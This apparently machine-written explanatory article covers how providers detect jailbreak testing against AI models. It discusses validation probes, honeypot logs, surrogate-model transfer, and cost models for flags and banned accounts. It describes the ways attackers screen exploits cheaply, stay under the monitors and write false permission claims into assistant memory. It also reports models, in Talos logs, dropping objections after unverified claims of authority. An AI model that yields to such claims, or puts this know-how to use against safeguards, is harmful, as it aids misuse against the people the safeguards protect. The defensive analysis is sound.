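# Detecting jailbreak testing against AI systems: cheap probes, burst detection, rate limits, canary prompts and honeytokens

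## Why attackers test a jailbreak before using it

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to refuse certain requests, and they add further checks around the trained model. Some users look for wording that gets past all of these safeguards. Someone who has written or found such wording doesn't yet know whether it works, but can find out by trying it on a quick, low-risk request before relying on it for anything serious. Such a test is called a *validation probe*. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, lists the practice as *Verify Attack* in its public catalogue of attacks on AI. Once attackers have checked that an approach works, they can carry out the real attack later, when they choose.

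Testing leaves traces that the company running the model can see, such as near-identical requests, clusters of blocked requests, and familiar test questions. Detecting jailbreak testing means finding those traces while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak that works.

### Exploit and payload

A jailbreak prompt has two parts. The *exploit* is the reusable wording that defeats the safeguard, and the *payload* is the harmful request it carries. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole prompt as e | p, the exploit joined to the payload. Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer writes a paragraph claiming that the rule is suspended for a staff quiz (the exploit), then asks who killed the colonel (the payload). If the exploit works, the customer can reuse it to ask about every other novel in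 the shop.

A *universal jailbreak* is an exploit that works with many payloads. In 2023 people shared and voted on such exploits on the website JailbreakChat, and the most popular entry on 9 June that year ended in an empty slot where users put their own question. A single-use jailbreak takes more effort per harmful answer, because somebody has to write a new one for each payload, and it is of little use to anyone else.

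In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set a stricter standard. They count a jailbreak as universal only if it reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers. They are concerned about non-experts who want to carry out a long technical process, such as making a chemical weapon. These people need dependable answers because they cannot check the science, and they need help at many separate steps, so a jailbreak that works on two questions in ten would not get them through the process. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity rates breadth separately, partly because a broad technique is more likely to cover every step when harm depends on completing several.

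Universal jailbreaks of well-guarded models are also hard to find, so an attacker who has one stands to lose the work that went into it. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000, but nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four against one version of the safeguards, which took an average of 27 hours each to find, and one against an improved version, which took 100 hours. Paid testers found none against a later design, although experts outside the bounty programme succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools.

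### The safeguards around a model

Safety training, which teaches the model itself to decline, is the innermost layer. The layer around it consists of *safety classifiers*, separate models that decide whether to block a request or an answer. In Sharma and colleagues' system, an input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off mid-sentence. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, and replaced the input classifier with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. A *flag* is a classifier's verdict that a request or answer breaks the rules.

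The classifiers can be separated from the model they protect. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An exploit aimed at Fable therefore has to both get the model to help and avoid triggering the classifiers, and an attacker can succeed at the first but fail at the second.

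Slower measures back up the classifiers and do not depend on catching a particular request as it arrives. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring, which means reviewing past usage for signs of misuse. An operator can also warn a user, or restrict or close their account.

### One bit per query

An attacker with *black-box access* can send requests and read replies but cannot look inside the model. According to MITRE's *Black-Box Optimization*, black-box attacks are generally less effective and take more queries than attacks on a model whose internals the attacker can inspect, and they may run over a connection that the victim is watching.

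Attackers also learn little from each reply. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) points out that classifiers such as Anthropic's give only *one-bit feedback* per query, flagged or not flagged. The attacker gets no score and no hint as to which sentence triggered the flag. A yes-or-no reply can at best halve a list of possibilities, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. If one candidate exploit in a hundred gets through, the average reply carries H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits with p = 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. Attackers need long runs of attempts because most replies are blocks, and an expected block teaches them almost nothing.

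A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may still produce poor answers. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions, it got 74.2% right without a jailbreak, but 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks. So an attacker still has to find out how much of the model's ability remains, and the easiest way is to ask questions whose answers they already know.

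Even skilled testers work by repetition. Before Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a firm called Trajectory Labs attacked an older Claude model fitted with Fable's safeguards. SC Media reported that the firm got the model to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, but needed custom software and five days of iteration to do it.

### One flag and a hundred

Defenders also have trouble interpreting flags, because legitimate users set off classifiers too. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. If all of those flags are mistakes and a legitimate account sends 200 requests a month, it gets 0.1 flags a month on average, and roughly one such account in ten gets at least one. If one account in 10,000 belongs to somebody testing jailbreaks, there are about 950 innocent accounts with a flag for every tester, so a flag alone doesn't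 justify closing an account.

If the threshold were five flags in the month and mistaken flags were independent, fewer than one legitimate account in ten million would reach it, and testers would outnumber those accounts by more than a thousand to one. But mistaken flags are not independent. A security engineer whose daily work resembles prohibited use will trigger the same classifier repeatedly, so the true ratio is much worse for the defender. Operators also deliberately set their classifiers to flag broadly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch, and some of the requests they caught were harmless.

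Blocked requests are stronger evidence of jailbreak testing when they are related. A hundred versions of the same request, each reworded slightly after the last one failed, have few innocent explanations, the most likely being that a researcher is testing the safeguard with permission. If the requests are on scattered subjects, the classifier may just be badly tuned. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, sent in the hope that one works, as its example of an attack that is visible only across many requests.

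A *stateless* defence judges each request alone, while a *stateful* one remembers earlier requests and judges them together with the new one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues for stateful defences in general, because an attacker can break a harmful task into steps that each look benign, which a stateless defence will not detect. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) applies the idea to misuse spread across many accounts.

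Detecting jailbreak tests across multiple requests requires records of past usage, but many businesses buy access to AI models on the condition that the provider keeps none of their data. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required customers to accept 30 days' retention because, as its *Covered Models* explains, the safeguards had to work over a window of past usage. Companies in regulated industries objected. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledges that the safety systems then compatible with zero retention looked at each interaction individually, and previews a replacement that works across interactions. In September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its requirement. Anthropic plans to monitor records held in the customer's own cloud storage. Until that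 system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention, which leaves less data for any detection method that relies on an account's past requests.

### Burned jailbreaks

A jailbreak is *burned* once the defender has seen it and can respond by patching the safeguard and closing the account that sent it. The patch can come quickly because the safeguard classifier is separate from the model, so an operator can update it far more often. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the newest jailbreaks. On data from 2023, they retrained a detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. The share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, at a *false positive rate* (the share of legitimate requests wrongly flagged) of 0.1%.

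Within days of Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon had found what Anthropic considered a minor way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reports that a newly trained classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic learned of the technique from a report rather than from its own traffic, but the result for attackers was the same. Published jailbreaks in general seem unreliable. SC Media also reported that an outside partner tried 30 public techniques on the launch version of Fable, and that the model complied with none of the single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks.

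An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak with many payloads, which makes it valuable but also easy to lose. Even a test with a trivial payload contains the same exploit as the real attack, so each test risks exposing it to defenders. Piet and colleagues built a tool called Active Monitoring that separates the exploit in a suspicious prompt from its payload, attaches the exploit to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. It caught some new kinds of jailbreak that their trained detector had missed. Attackers who lose one jailbreak can still use their skills to write others, though. A detector that the team trained on one month of data and did not update missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, as new ones came into circulation.

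So each test gives the attacker some information but risks exposing the search. In a toy model, tests are independent, and each has a probability p of finding a working exploit and a probability q of exposing the search. The attacker then finds an exploit before being exposed with a probability of about p/(p + q). If p is one in a thousand and q is one in a hundred, that probability is one in eleven, so a defender who notices only one test in a hundred would stop ten searches out of eleven. Better classifiers lower p. Stateful detection raises q, and raises it further with each related request, though this model holds q constant.

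The model is too favorable to the defender in another way. MITRE warns that verification may be hard to detect, because the adversary may need very few queries or may use an offline copy of the AI model. Someone who gets a finished exploit from a friend needs only one or two probes, so q has little effect. Offline copies are less of a worry when the safeguards include private classifiers, because the attacker can't copy those and must eventually test against a live service. That service can be different from the one they plan to attack, since many applications are built on the same few models and share their weaknesses. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* describes adversaries who look for a jailbreak through a model's own interface and then use it against applications built on that model.

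### Canaries, honeytokens and decoys

Some defences set traps for attackers who are testing a jailbreak. A *canary prompt* is a known test request that a defender watches for in traffic, or runs against its own model to check whether a safeguard still holds. A *honeytoken* is a planted string or credential with no legitimate use, so when it appears, the defender can tell who found it and tried it. A *decoy answer* is a harmless reply that looks like the product of a successful jailbreak. It makes the attacker's one bit of feedback unreliable, because a request that wasn't blocked may still have failed.

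Here, "canary" always refers to a canary prompt, and "honeytoken" refers to anything planted for an intruder to find. The word "canary" has other meanings elsewhere. Software engineers use "canary release" for trying a new version on a few users first. The makers of AI benchmarks put a canary string in their files so that developers can keep the test out of training data, and security firms sell honeytokens as "canary tokens".

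### Catching the search

These methods all try to detect the search for a jailbreak, whereas a safety classifier judges whether a single exchange breaks the rules. Piet and colleagues wanted their detector to block every successful jailbreak and let it label unsuccessful ones either way, which is sensible if the purpose is to prevent harmful answers. But for a defender who wants to catch the search, failed attempts are most of the evidence. The test questions may be ones that any encyclopaedia answers, and the defender has to judge an account, or a group of accounts, over hours or weeks. The classifiers do not flag the exploit that ends the search, so the warning has to come from earlier attempts.

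## The cheap probes attackers send

Attackers need a model to test a jailbreak on, and many would rather not use an account in their own name. Their first probes therefore check only whether an *endpoint* (the network address where programs send their requests) or a stolen key works. Attackers then find out which model is behind it, then what that model refuses, and finally whether a candidate exploit gets a mild payload through. Security firms have counted access probes in the tens of thousands, but public records of jailbreak tests are rare.

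### Finding an endpoint or key that works

A probe for access can be a single word, because any reply shows that the endpoint is live and accepts the key. Most of what outsiders know about these probes comes from *honeypots*, fake servers that security firms put on the internet to record who connects. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, ran honeypots imitating Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own hardware. Starting on 28 December 2025, two IP addresses opened 80,469 sessions in eleven days, about five a minute, and tried more than 73 model endpoints covering every major developer. They sent "hi" 32,716 times and an empty message 8,073 times. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for misconfigured proxies that would pass requests on to commercial models at the owner's expense.

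Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, recorded about 60,000 requests of this kind from 235 addresses between 22 February and 3 June 2026. Some were greetings, and others were queries for the server's software version. One address sent "hello" to 31 models in about 23,000 requests while rotating through 40 keys, including placeholder values that careless owners never change. Another sent "Hi" to eight models 2,619 times each. Because these two addresses sent about 44,000 of the requests, the total is a poor measure of how many people are probing.

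Every greeting sent to a honeypot is suspicious, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one. Real services also get greetings from ordinary users and short messages from monitoring software checking that the system is up. Their defenders therefore have to look at the pattern around a greeting, such as one address trying many keys, one key suddenly in use from a new location, or the same word sent to every model on a list.

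Some of this probing supports the resale of access to AI models. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe an operation that their company, Pillar Security, traced through 35,000 honeypot sessions. Scanners find exposed endpoints. Two to eight hours later, on average, a validator tries placeholder keys, checks which models are available and assesses the quality of the replies. A marketplace then sells the access at 40% to 60% below the normal price. One of GreyNoise's two addresses falls within the block that Cohen and Fogel attribute to the operation, so the two firms may have recorded some of the same traffic, and adding their counts together could count it twice.

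Resale also means that the person who uses the access is not the one who probed for it. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a repost of a security diary from August 2026, describes a honeypot that somebody found and added to a pool of "free" model access. The honeypot then received a real coding session, including its history and file listings. A probe and a later jailbreak on the same endpoint may therefore come from different people.

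### Identifying the model

The two addresses GreyNoise reported also sent the question "How many states are there in the United States?", 27,778 times on its own and 17,979 times with questions about the date and the model's name. Stevens (2026) reported the same question from honeypot logs in *How many states are there in the United States?*, a diary entry for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer security-monitoring service. Stevens interpreted it as a search for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit.

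Bob Rudis of GreyNoise told IT Brew that the question can detect a model and help tell one from another, since early models in particular had trouble with it. GreyNoise also logged 2,024 requests to count a letter in "strawberry". These questions have short answers that a script can check, and they look like idle curiosity.

Many attackers don't send the model a prompt. Zenity Labs counted about 31,000 requests for the server's list of available models, from roughly 1,000 addresses, but only 446 prompts asking a model to identify itself, from 57 addresses. Requests for the list contain no prompt for a safety classifier to check, but they are recorded in the server's access log.

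Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes intruders who got into a proxy through its default key and asked the model for its name. Knowing the provider let them decide whether to steal the stored keys, use up the owner's quota or move on. An attacker with a collection of jailbreaks has another reason to ask, because a prompt that works on one model may fail on another.

### What the honeypot campaigns show about jailbreaks

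The honeypot campaigns mainly tested for access rather than jailbreaks. No model's safeguards block requests to say hello or count states, so the replies don't show what a model would refuse. Zenity Labs also lists probes that asked for a model's hidden instructions or told it to disregard them, and Cohen and Fogel report similar attempts, but neither gives a separate count. These figures can't show how common jailbreak testing is.

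Honeypots are also a poor place to look for jailbreak testing. An exposed Ollama server usually runs an open model that attackers could download anyway, and they mainly want its free computing power. Anyone who wants to defeat the safeguards on Claude or GPT has to send requests to Anthropic or OpenAI, so those companies hold the relevant records. Coverage is thin even for access probes, as Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* notes that few honeypots imitate AI systems so far.

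The campaigns show that attackers who test at scale choose innocuous prompts, probably to avoid setting off alerts. They reuse the exact wording thousands of times, so a defender can set an alert on known test questions.

They may also supply the accounts for later jailbreak tests. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some attackers appeared to be using compromised company accounts and keys. An attacker who tests a jailbreak this way risks someone else's account, and the flags appear in the history of a customer who had behaved normally until then.

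### Finding where refusals begin

The next kind of probe tests the safeguards. An attacker can start with a textbook question about a forbidden subject and get more specific until the model declines. They learn how much they can get without an exploit and which request would make a useful test later. They may also be able to tell a refusal in the model's own words from a block by a classifier, which shows them which layer they have to defeat.

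The defender sees one account stay on one subject while its requests become more sensitive and the answers turn into blocks. A student or a novelist might produce this pattern once. Someone mapping the safeguard would be more likely to return to the point where the blocks begin and try small variations on either side of it. With enough of the safeguard's decisions, an attacker can train a copy of it. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) found that such copies remained good at predicting the safeguard's decisions on a kind of attack they had not trained on.

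### Trying an exploit on a mild payload

An attacker testing a candidate exploit needs a payload that the model normally refuses, because an answer to a harmless question wouldn't show that the exploit worked. They also want a payload mild enough that a flag won't lead to human review. That leaves a fairly narrow range of requests, and the attacker has to check that the model refuses the payload when it is sent without the exploit.

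A tester who skips that check can badly overestimate an exploit. When *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) sent a set of harmful requests to two commercial models with no attack attached, they succeeded 24% of the time on GPT-5 and 30% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who tried only the version with the exploit would have credited the exploit with all of those answers.

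A careful test therefore leaves two requests in the records: the payload alone, which the model refuses, and the same payload inside a much longer text. If the exploit works, the long text will probably reappear around a different payload.

A mild payload is useful to the attacker only if success with it predicts success with the serious one. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. The researchers used a method that tries known jailbreaks on a range of requests to find which jailbreaks work best. When they limited the later requests to single subject areas, the average success rate differed by at most about 6% from the unrestricted result. So what an attacker learns on one subject is, on average, a fair guide to others.

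Safeguards aimed at particular subjects make mild tests less informative. An exploit that gets Claude Fable 5.2 to write an insulting poem may never have triggered its cybersecurity and biology classifiers. To learn whether the exploit can get past them, the attacker has to send a request about one of those subjects, where a flag is most likely. These safeguards therefore push attackers towards tests that are easier to notice.

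Attackers can easily find jailbreak prompts to test. The security firm Bitsight reported in September 2026 that old prompts, some from 2023, were still circulating. But defenders can collect them too, and recognise an old prompt whether or not it still works.

### Prompt logs recovered from attackers

The best direct evidence on how attackers deal with refusals comes from an analysis published in August 2026 by Talos, Cisco's threat-research group. It covered logs from machines running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Attackers mostly claimed to have permission, saying that they owned the server or were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to report security flaws). The model often then complied. In one case, a model objected that a mass mailing would go to people who had never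 signed up. The sender claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the sender's own site, and the model dropped its objection without proof.

Few of these exchanges look like validation probes, because the attackers argued for the job they wanted done in the same conversation instead of setting up a separate test with a mild payload. The trace is a refusal, a claim of authority and the same request again. There may be no burst to detect, and a professional security tester would write much the same thing. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are in a difficult position because they have to support people who do this work for a living.

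One attacker built something closer to a reusable exploit by writing the claim of permission into the assistant's persistent memory, so it applied to every later session without further argument. If a provider can see that memory, identical text at the start of unrelated jobs is a much better clue than any single request. Other attackers split risky work across sessions and files, and a stateless defence would judge each piece separately.

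Talos also watched an attacker spend a long time trying to persuade a model with safeguards, then give up and switch to an uncensored one, which did what the attacker asked. To the first model's provider, a series of refusals followed by no further requests would look like a safeguard that had worked.

Talos doesn't say how many attempts the attackers made or what proportion succeeded. Attackers exposed the logs by mistake, so careful attackers are probably missing. The cases also come largely from hacking and fraud, where permission can make the difference between a legitimate job and a crime. A claim of ownership is less likely to help someone who wants a chemical weapon. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* is closer to a record of testing, because it reports jailbreak attempts and repeated rewording of prompts in logs from an intrusion into Mexican government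 bodies.

### Testing on downloadable models

The largest blind spot is testing that never reaches the provider. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model to use as a *surrogate* for the target, try thousands of candidate jailbreaks on it, and send the provider only the best.

How much this helps an attacker depends on how often a jailbreak that works on the surrogate also works on the target, and recent results vary widely. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built attacks on an open model with 14 billion parameters, covering 169 combinations of risk, setting and technique. When they sent these attacks to other models without adapting them, the average success rate was 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. On other open models it ranged from 24% to 68%.

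In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) took 40 of their most harmful successful attacks on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and tried them on other models. Twenty-eight worked on GPT-5 and 28 on Gemini 3 Flash, but only seven worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and six on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The method of attack also matters a great deal. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), prompts from a small open model succeeded 64% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while an older method starting from the same model succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks*, jailbreak images hardly carried over. Compared with no attack, the best raised the success rate on GPT-5 by two percentage points and lowered it on Claude Sonnet 4.5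 by ten.

The higher figures should be discounted somewhat. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent only attacks that had already done very well on the surrogate. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the requests succeeded on the commercial models without the optimised attacks, so some might have succeeded anyway. Their requests also cover misinformation and bad financial advice as well as hacking. None of these studies tested the current Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

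An attacker does better with a surrogate that resembles the target. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairings of 20 open models and found that jailbreaks carried over more readily between models that represent text in similar ways internally. No very similar pair showed weak transfer. Similar representations might help explain why attacks on an OpenAI open model worked so well on GPT-5. But the attacks worked equally well on Gemini 3 Flash, so a shared developer can't be the whole explanation.

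Even a low carry-over rate helps the attacker when the defender relies on catching the search. In the earlier toy model, the attacker won one time in eleven. If private testing raises each test's chance of success to 17.5% and the chance of exposure stays the same, the attacker wins about 95% of the time. That estimate is too high where private classifiers guard the subject. Candidates from one search also resemble each other, so they may all fail together. Still, the defender may see only a handful of long, finished prompts with no drafts before them.

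Defenders can also use the way jailbreaks carry over between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates using small models to screen prompts before the main model receives them. In its example, a jailbreak written against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also drew unsafe answers from a 125-million-parameter model. If enough jailbreaks carry over this way, a provider could catch a finished jailbreak the first time an attacker sends it, even with no record of the tests that produced it.

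## What testing costs in queries, flags and accounts

Attackers who test jailbreaks on a live service pay for each request and risk losing the account that sent it. Researchers have found universal jailbreaks with only a few hundred dollars' worth of queries, but they used accounts that the providers had exempted from bans. Without that exemption, replacing closed accounts may cost an attacker far more than the queries do.

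### Why flagged queries cost more

Researchers used to measure an attack on a classifier by the number of queries it took. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this leaves out the main expense. A social network pays little attention to an ordinary holiday photo, but a photo that its filter flags as indecent can get the account throttled or suspended. They therefore priced flagged queries separately. In slightly simplified notation, the cost of an attack is

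C = c_q N + c_f F

N is the total number of queries, and c_q is the cost of each one in fees, computing and time. F is the number of queries that the classifier flags, and c_f is the extra cost of each flag. In practice c_f is an average. For example, if a provider closes an account at its tenth flag, c_f is a tenth of the cost of an account.

F tends to be large because attackers can find a classifier's limits only by crossing them. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five existing attacks on an image classifier, counting a query as flagged whenever the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted to avoid. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. Even the attack that used the fewest queries drew 244 flags from 328 queries.

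Researchers used the published rules of Facebook and Twitter to estimate that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. They then redesigned existing attacks to draw fewer flags, though this took more queries overall. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, one original attack needed 225 queries and drew 172 flags, while its redesigned version needed 311 queries and drew 79. On a site that restricts accounts after seven violations, the redesign would cut the number of accounts needed from 25 to 12.

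Other redesigned attacks sent hundreds of times as many queries as the originals, which makes sense only if unflagged queries use almost none of an attacker's resources. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) argues that they use more than that. X (formerly Twitter) allows 2,400 posts a day, so a million unflagged queries would use up the daily allowance of about 400 accounts, while the 100 flags that came with them would close only about ten. An attacker in no hurry could use fewer accounts over more days. The paper presents attacks designed for any ratio of c_f to c_q and reports improvements of up to 40% over earlier methods. A provider that penalises only flags gives attackers a reason to send more unflagged queries. If the provider also limits total volume, those extra queries require more accounts or more time.

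Work on language models has begun to count queries as a risk to the attacker. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) proposed a score that gives less credit for a jailbreak that took many calls to the target, since each call is another chance for the defender to notice. But the penalty depends on the share of its own budget that a method uses. In their tests, a method with a budget of 20 calls lost a fifth of its score, while one with a budget of 250 lost only about 15%. The score also treats a flagged call like any other. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested counting the flags an attacker collects before succeeding, which is closer to what a provider needs to know.

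### What a search costs without bans

The most recent comparison of prices is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers combined known jailbreak techniques at random into 1,000 candidates. They counted a candidate as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that if one existed, an attacker using their approach would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

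Skill lowers the price. When an experienced tester chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 of them were universal on Grok 4.5. Validation probes lower it too. Timm and colleagues modelled an attacker who tries each candidate on a few requests and gives the full test, of about 100 requests, only to those that pass. This table shows the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak, taking the median of the five subject areas:

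| Requests in the first check | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (full test for every candidate) | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

Screening each candidate with three requests is enough to cut the cost by a factor of about eight for Grok and twelve for Gemini. Since the cost is roughly proportional to the number of requests, an attacker who does this also sends fewer requests that a defender could detect.

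These prices cover only the first term of the formula, c_q N, because Timm and colleagues multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of attempts and included nothing for flags or closed accounts. They also left out searches that adapt to the target's replies, which they considered too expensive to run on this scale. So the $14,200 is not a minimum for every kind of attacker.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran an adaptive search for jailbreaks against two of the best-guarded systems. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports that finding a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers, which then guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, took about 660,000 queries and $330. A search against GPT-5's input classifier took 800,000 queries and $210. The cost per query was about 0.05 cents in the first case and 0.026 cents in the second.

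An attacker starting from nothing would have paid much more, because the dollar figures leave out the months the institute spent developing the method. The institute also used a human-written jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals, and searched only for a way past the classifiers. It withheld details of the method, and when experienced engineers tried to rebuild it from the published description, the institute concluded that they would need substantial further research. But anyone with a working version could run it again for the price of the queries.

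The accounts were also exempt from bans. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* acknowledges that the search draws many flags, which would probably get an ordinary account closed. It recommends that providers add batch-level monitoring, a form of stateful defence, because checks on single exchanges are unlikely to stop the search.

### The price of accounts

How much the exemption saved depends on figures that the institute didn't publish, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that

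- the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries, the low end of what Debenedetti and colleagues found for image classifiers;
- the provider closes an account after ten flags;
- a new account costs $1.

The search then triggers 330,000 flags and uses up 33,000 accounts, each of which sends about 20 queries before it is closed. The accounts cost $33,000 and the queries cost $330, so c_f F is a hundred times c_q N.

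All three assumptions could be badly wrong. If s is the share of queries flagged, k the number of flags that closes an account and p the price of a new one, the formula becomes

C = N (c_q + s p / k)

Doubling s or p doubles the cost of accounts, and doubling k halves it. The assumption that matters most is therefore the one that could plausibly be wrong by the largest factor.

The flagged share probably matters least. Even if every query were flagged, the total would only double. In Debenedetti and colleagues' redesigned attack on the commercial detector, about a quarter of queries were flagged, which would halve the total.

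The number of flags the provider allows before closing an account matters more. Closing accounts at the first flag would raise the attacker's bill to $330,000, but many legitimate users who set off a classifier by mistake would lose their accounts too. At 100 flags the bill falls to $3,300. At 1,000 flags the accounts cost no more than the queries, and bans barely affect the price of a search. A large business customer with a security team might well reach 100 flags through normal work. An attacker who stole a key from such a customer would get the same flag limit as the customer, who would also pay for the attacker's queries.

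The price of an account varies most. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses prices that an older study collected for Google accounts verified by phone. An account with its own verification code cost just under 15 cents. One phone number can verify several accounts, so the cost could fall to about three cents per account if five shared a number. A provider could also ask for proof of identity, which costs much more to fake. *SoK* (2023), which compares what different identity checks cost an attacker, prices a fake ID at $200 and a fake credit card at $25 to $300.

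| Change to the basic example | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 | $33,000 |
| A quarter of queries flagged | 16,500 | $16,500 |
| All queries flagged | 66,000 | $66,000 |
| Account closed after 1 flag | 330,000 | $330,000 |
| Account closed after 100 flags | 3,300 | $3,300 |
| Five accounts share a phone number | 33,000 | $1,100 |
| Account needs its own verification code | 33,000 | $4,800 |
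| Account needs its own $25 fake card | 33,000 | $825,000 |
| Account needs its own fake ID | 33,000 | $6.6 million |

Opening accounts with fake IDs costs about 6,000 times as much as opening them with shared phone numbers. Nobody has published what it costs to open Anthropic or OpenAI accounts in bulk, and the Google prices are only a stand-in. But the comparison suggests that a provider with weak checks on new accounts gets little protection from closing old ones. An attacker who steals accounts doesn't have to pass even strict checks.

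The formula treats every account as a separate purchase. An attacker with 33,000 accounts would probably open them in bulk, and a provider that could link them might close them all after catching a few. The attacker would then lose every account and any progress that depended on them, and c_f would be much higher than a tenth of an account.

Timm and colleagues warn that people who meet strong safeguards on one model could look for another that will help them, so raising the cost at one provider may also just move the attacker elsewhere. If Grok 4.5 is capable enough for the task, the attacker can search against it for $58, however much a search against Claude would cost. High costs at one provider give the most protection when its model can do something that its competitors' models can't.

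### From effort to risk

The number of dollars or accounts needed to get past a safeguard shows whether it is good enough only if the developer also knows how many people would spend that much and what they could do afterwards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to make this judgment. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and it measures the attacker's effort in time.

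The developer first hires testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests that represent the steps towards the harm. Each tester's results give a curve of requests answered against hours spent. When a tester would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds a penalty to their time. Actually banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make their results erratic. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the testers can't use. If a replacement account took five minutes, the 33,000 closures in the basic example would add 2,750 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, though automation would reduce that.

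The developer then turns the time into an estimate of annual harm:

R = a D ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year and D the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer gets p(t) for an unguarded model from experts and tests of what the model can do. Safeguards then stretch it out:

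p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a person who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those r requests, including the penalties for closed accounts. Suppose someone needs 100 answers and asks for five a day. Without safeguards, they finish in 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, they reach the same chance of success on day 60. The safeguards reduce the risk to the extent that people give up between day 20 and day 60.

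Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist if it did not release the model, because some people would cause the harm anyway. The remainder is the risk that the guarded model adds, and the developer releases the model only if that risk is below a limit set in advance.

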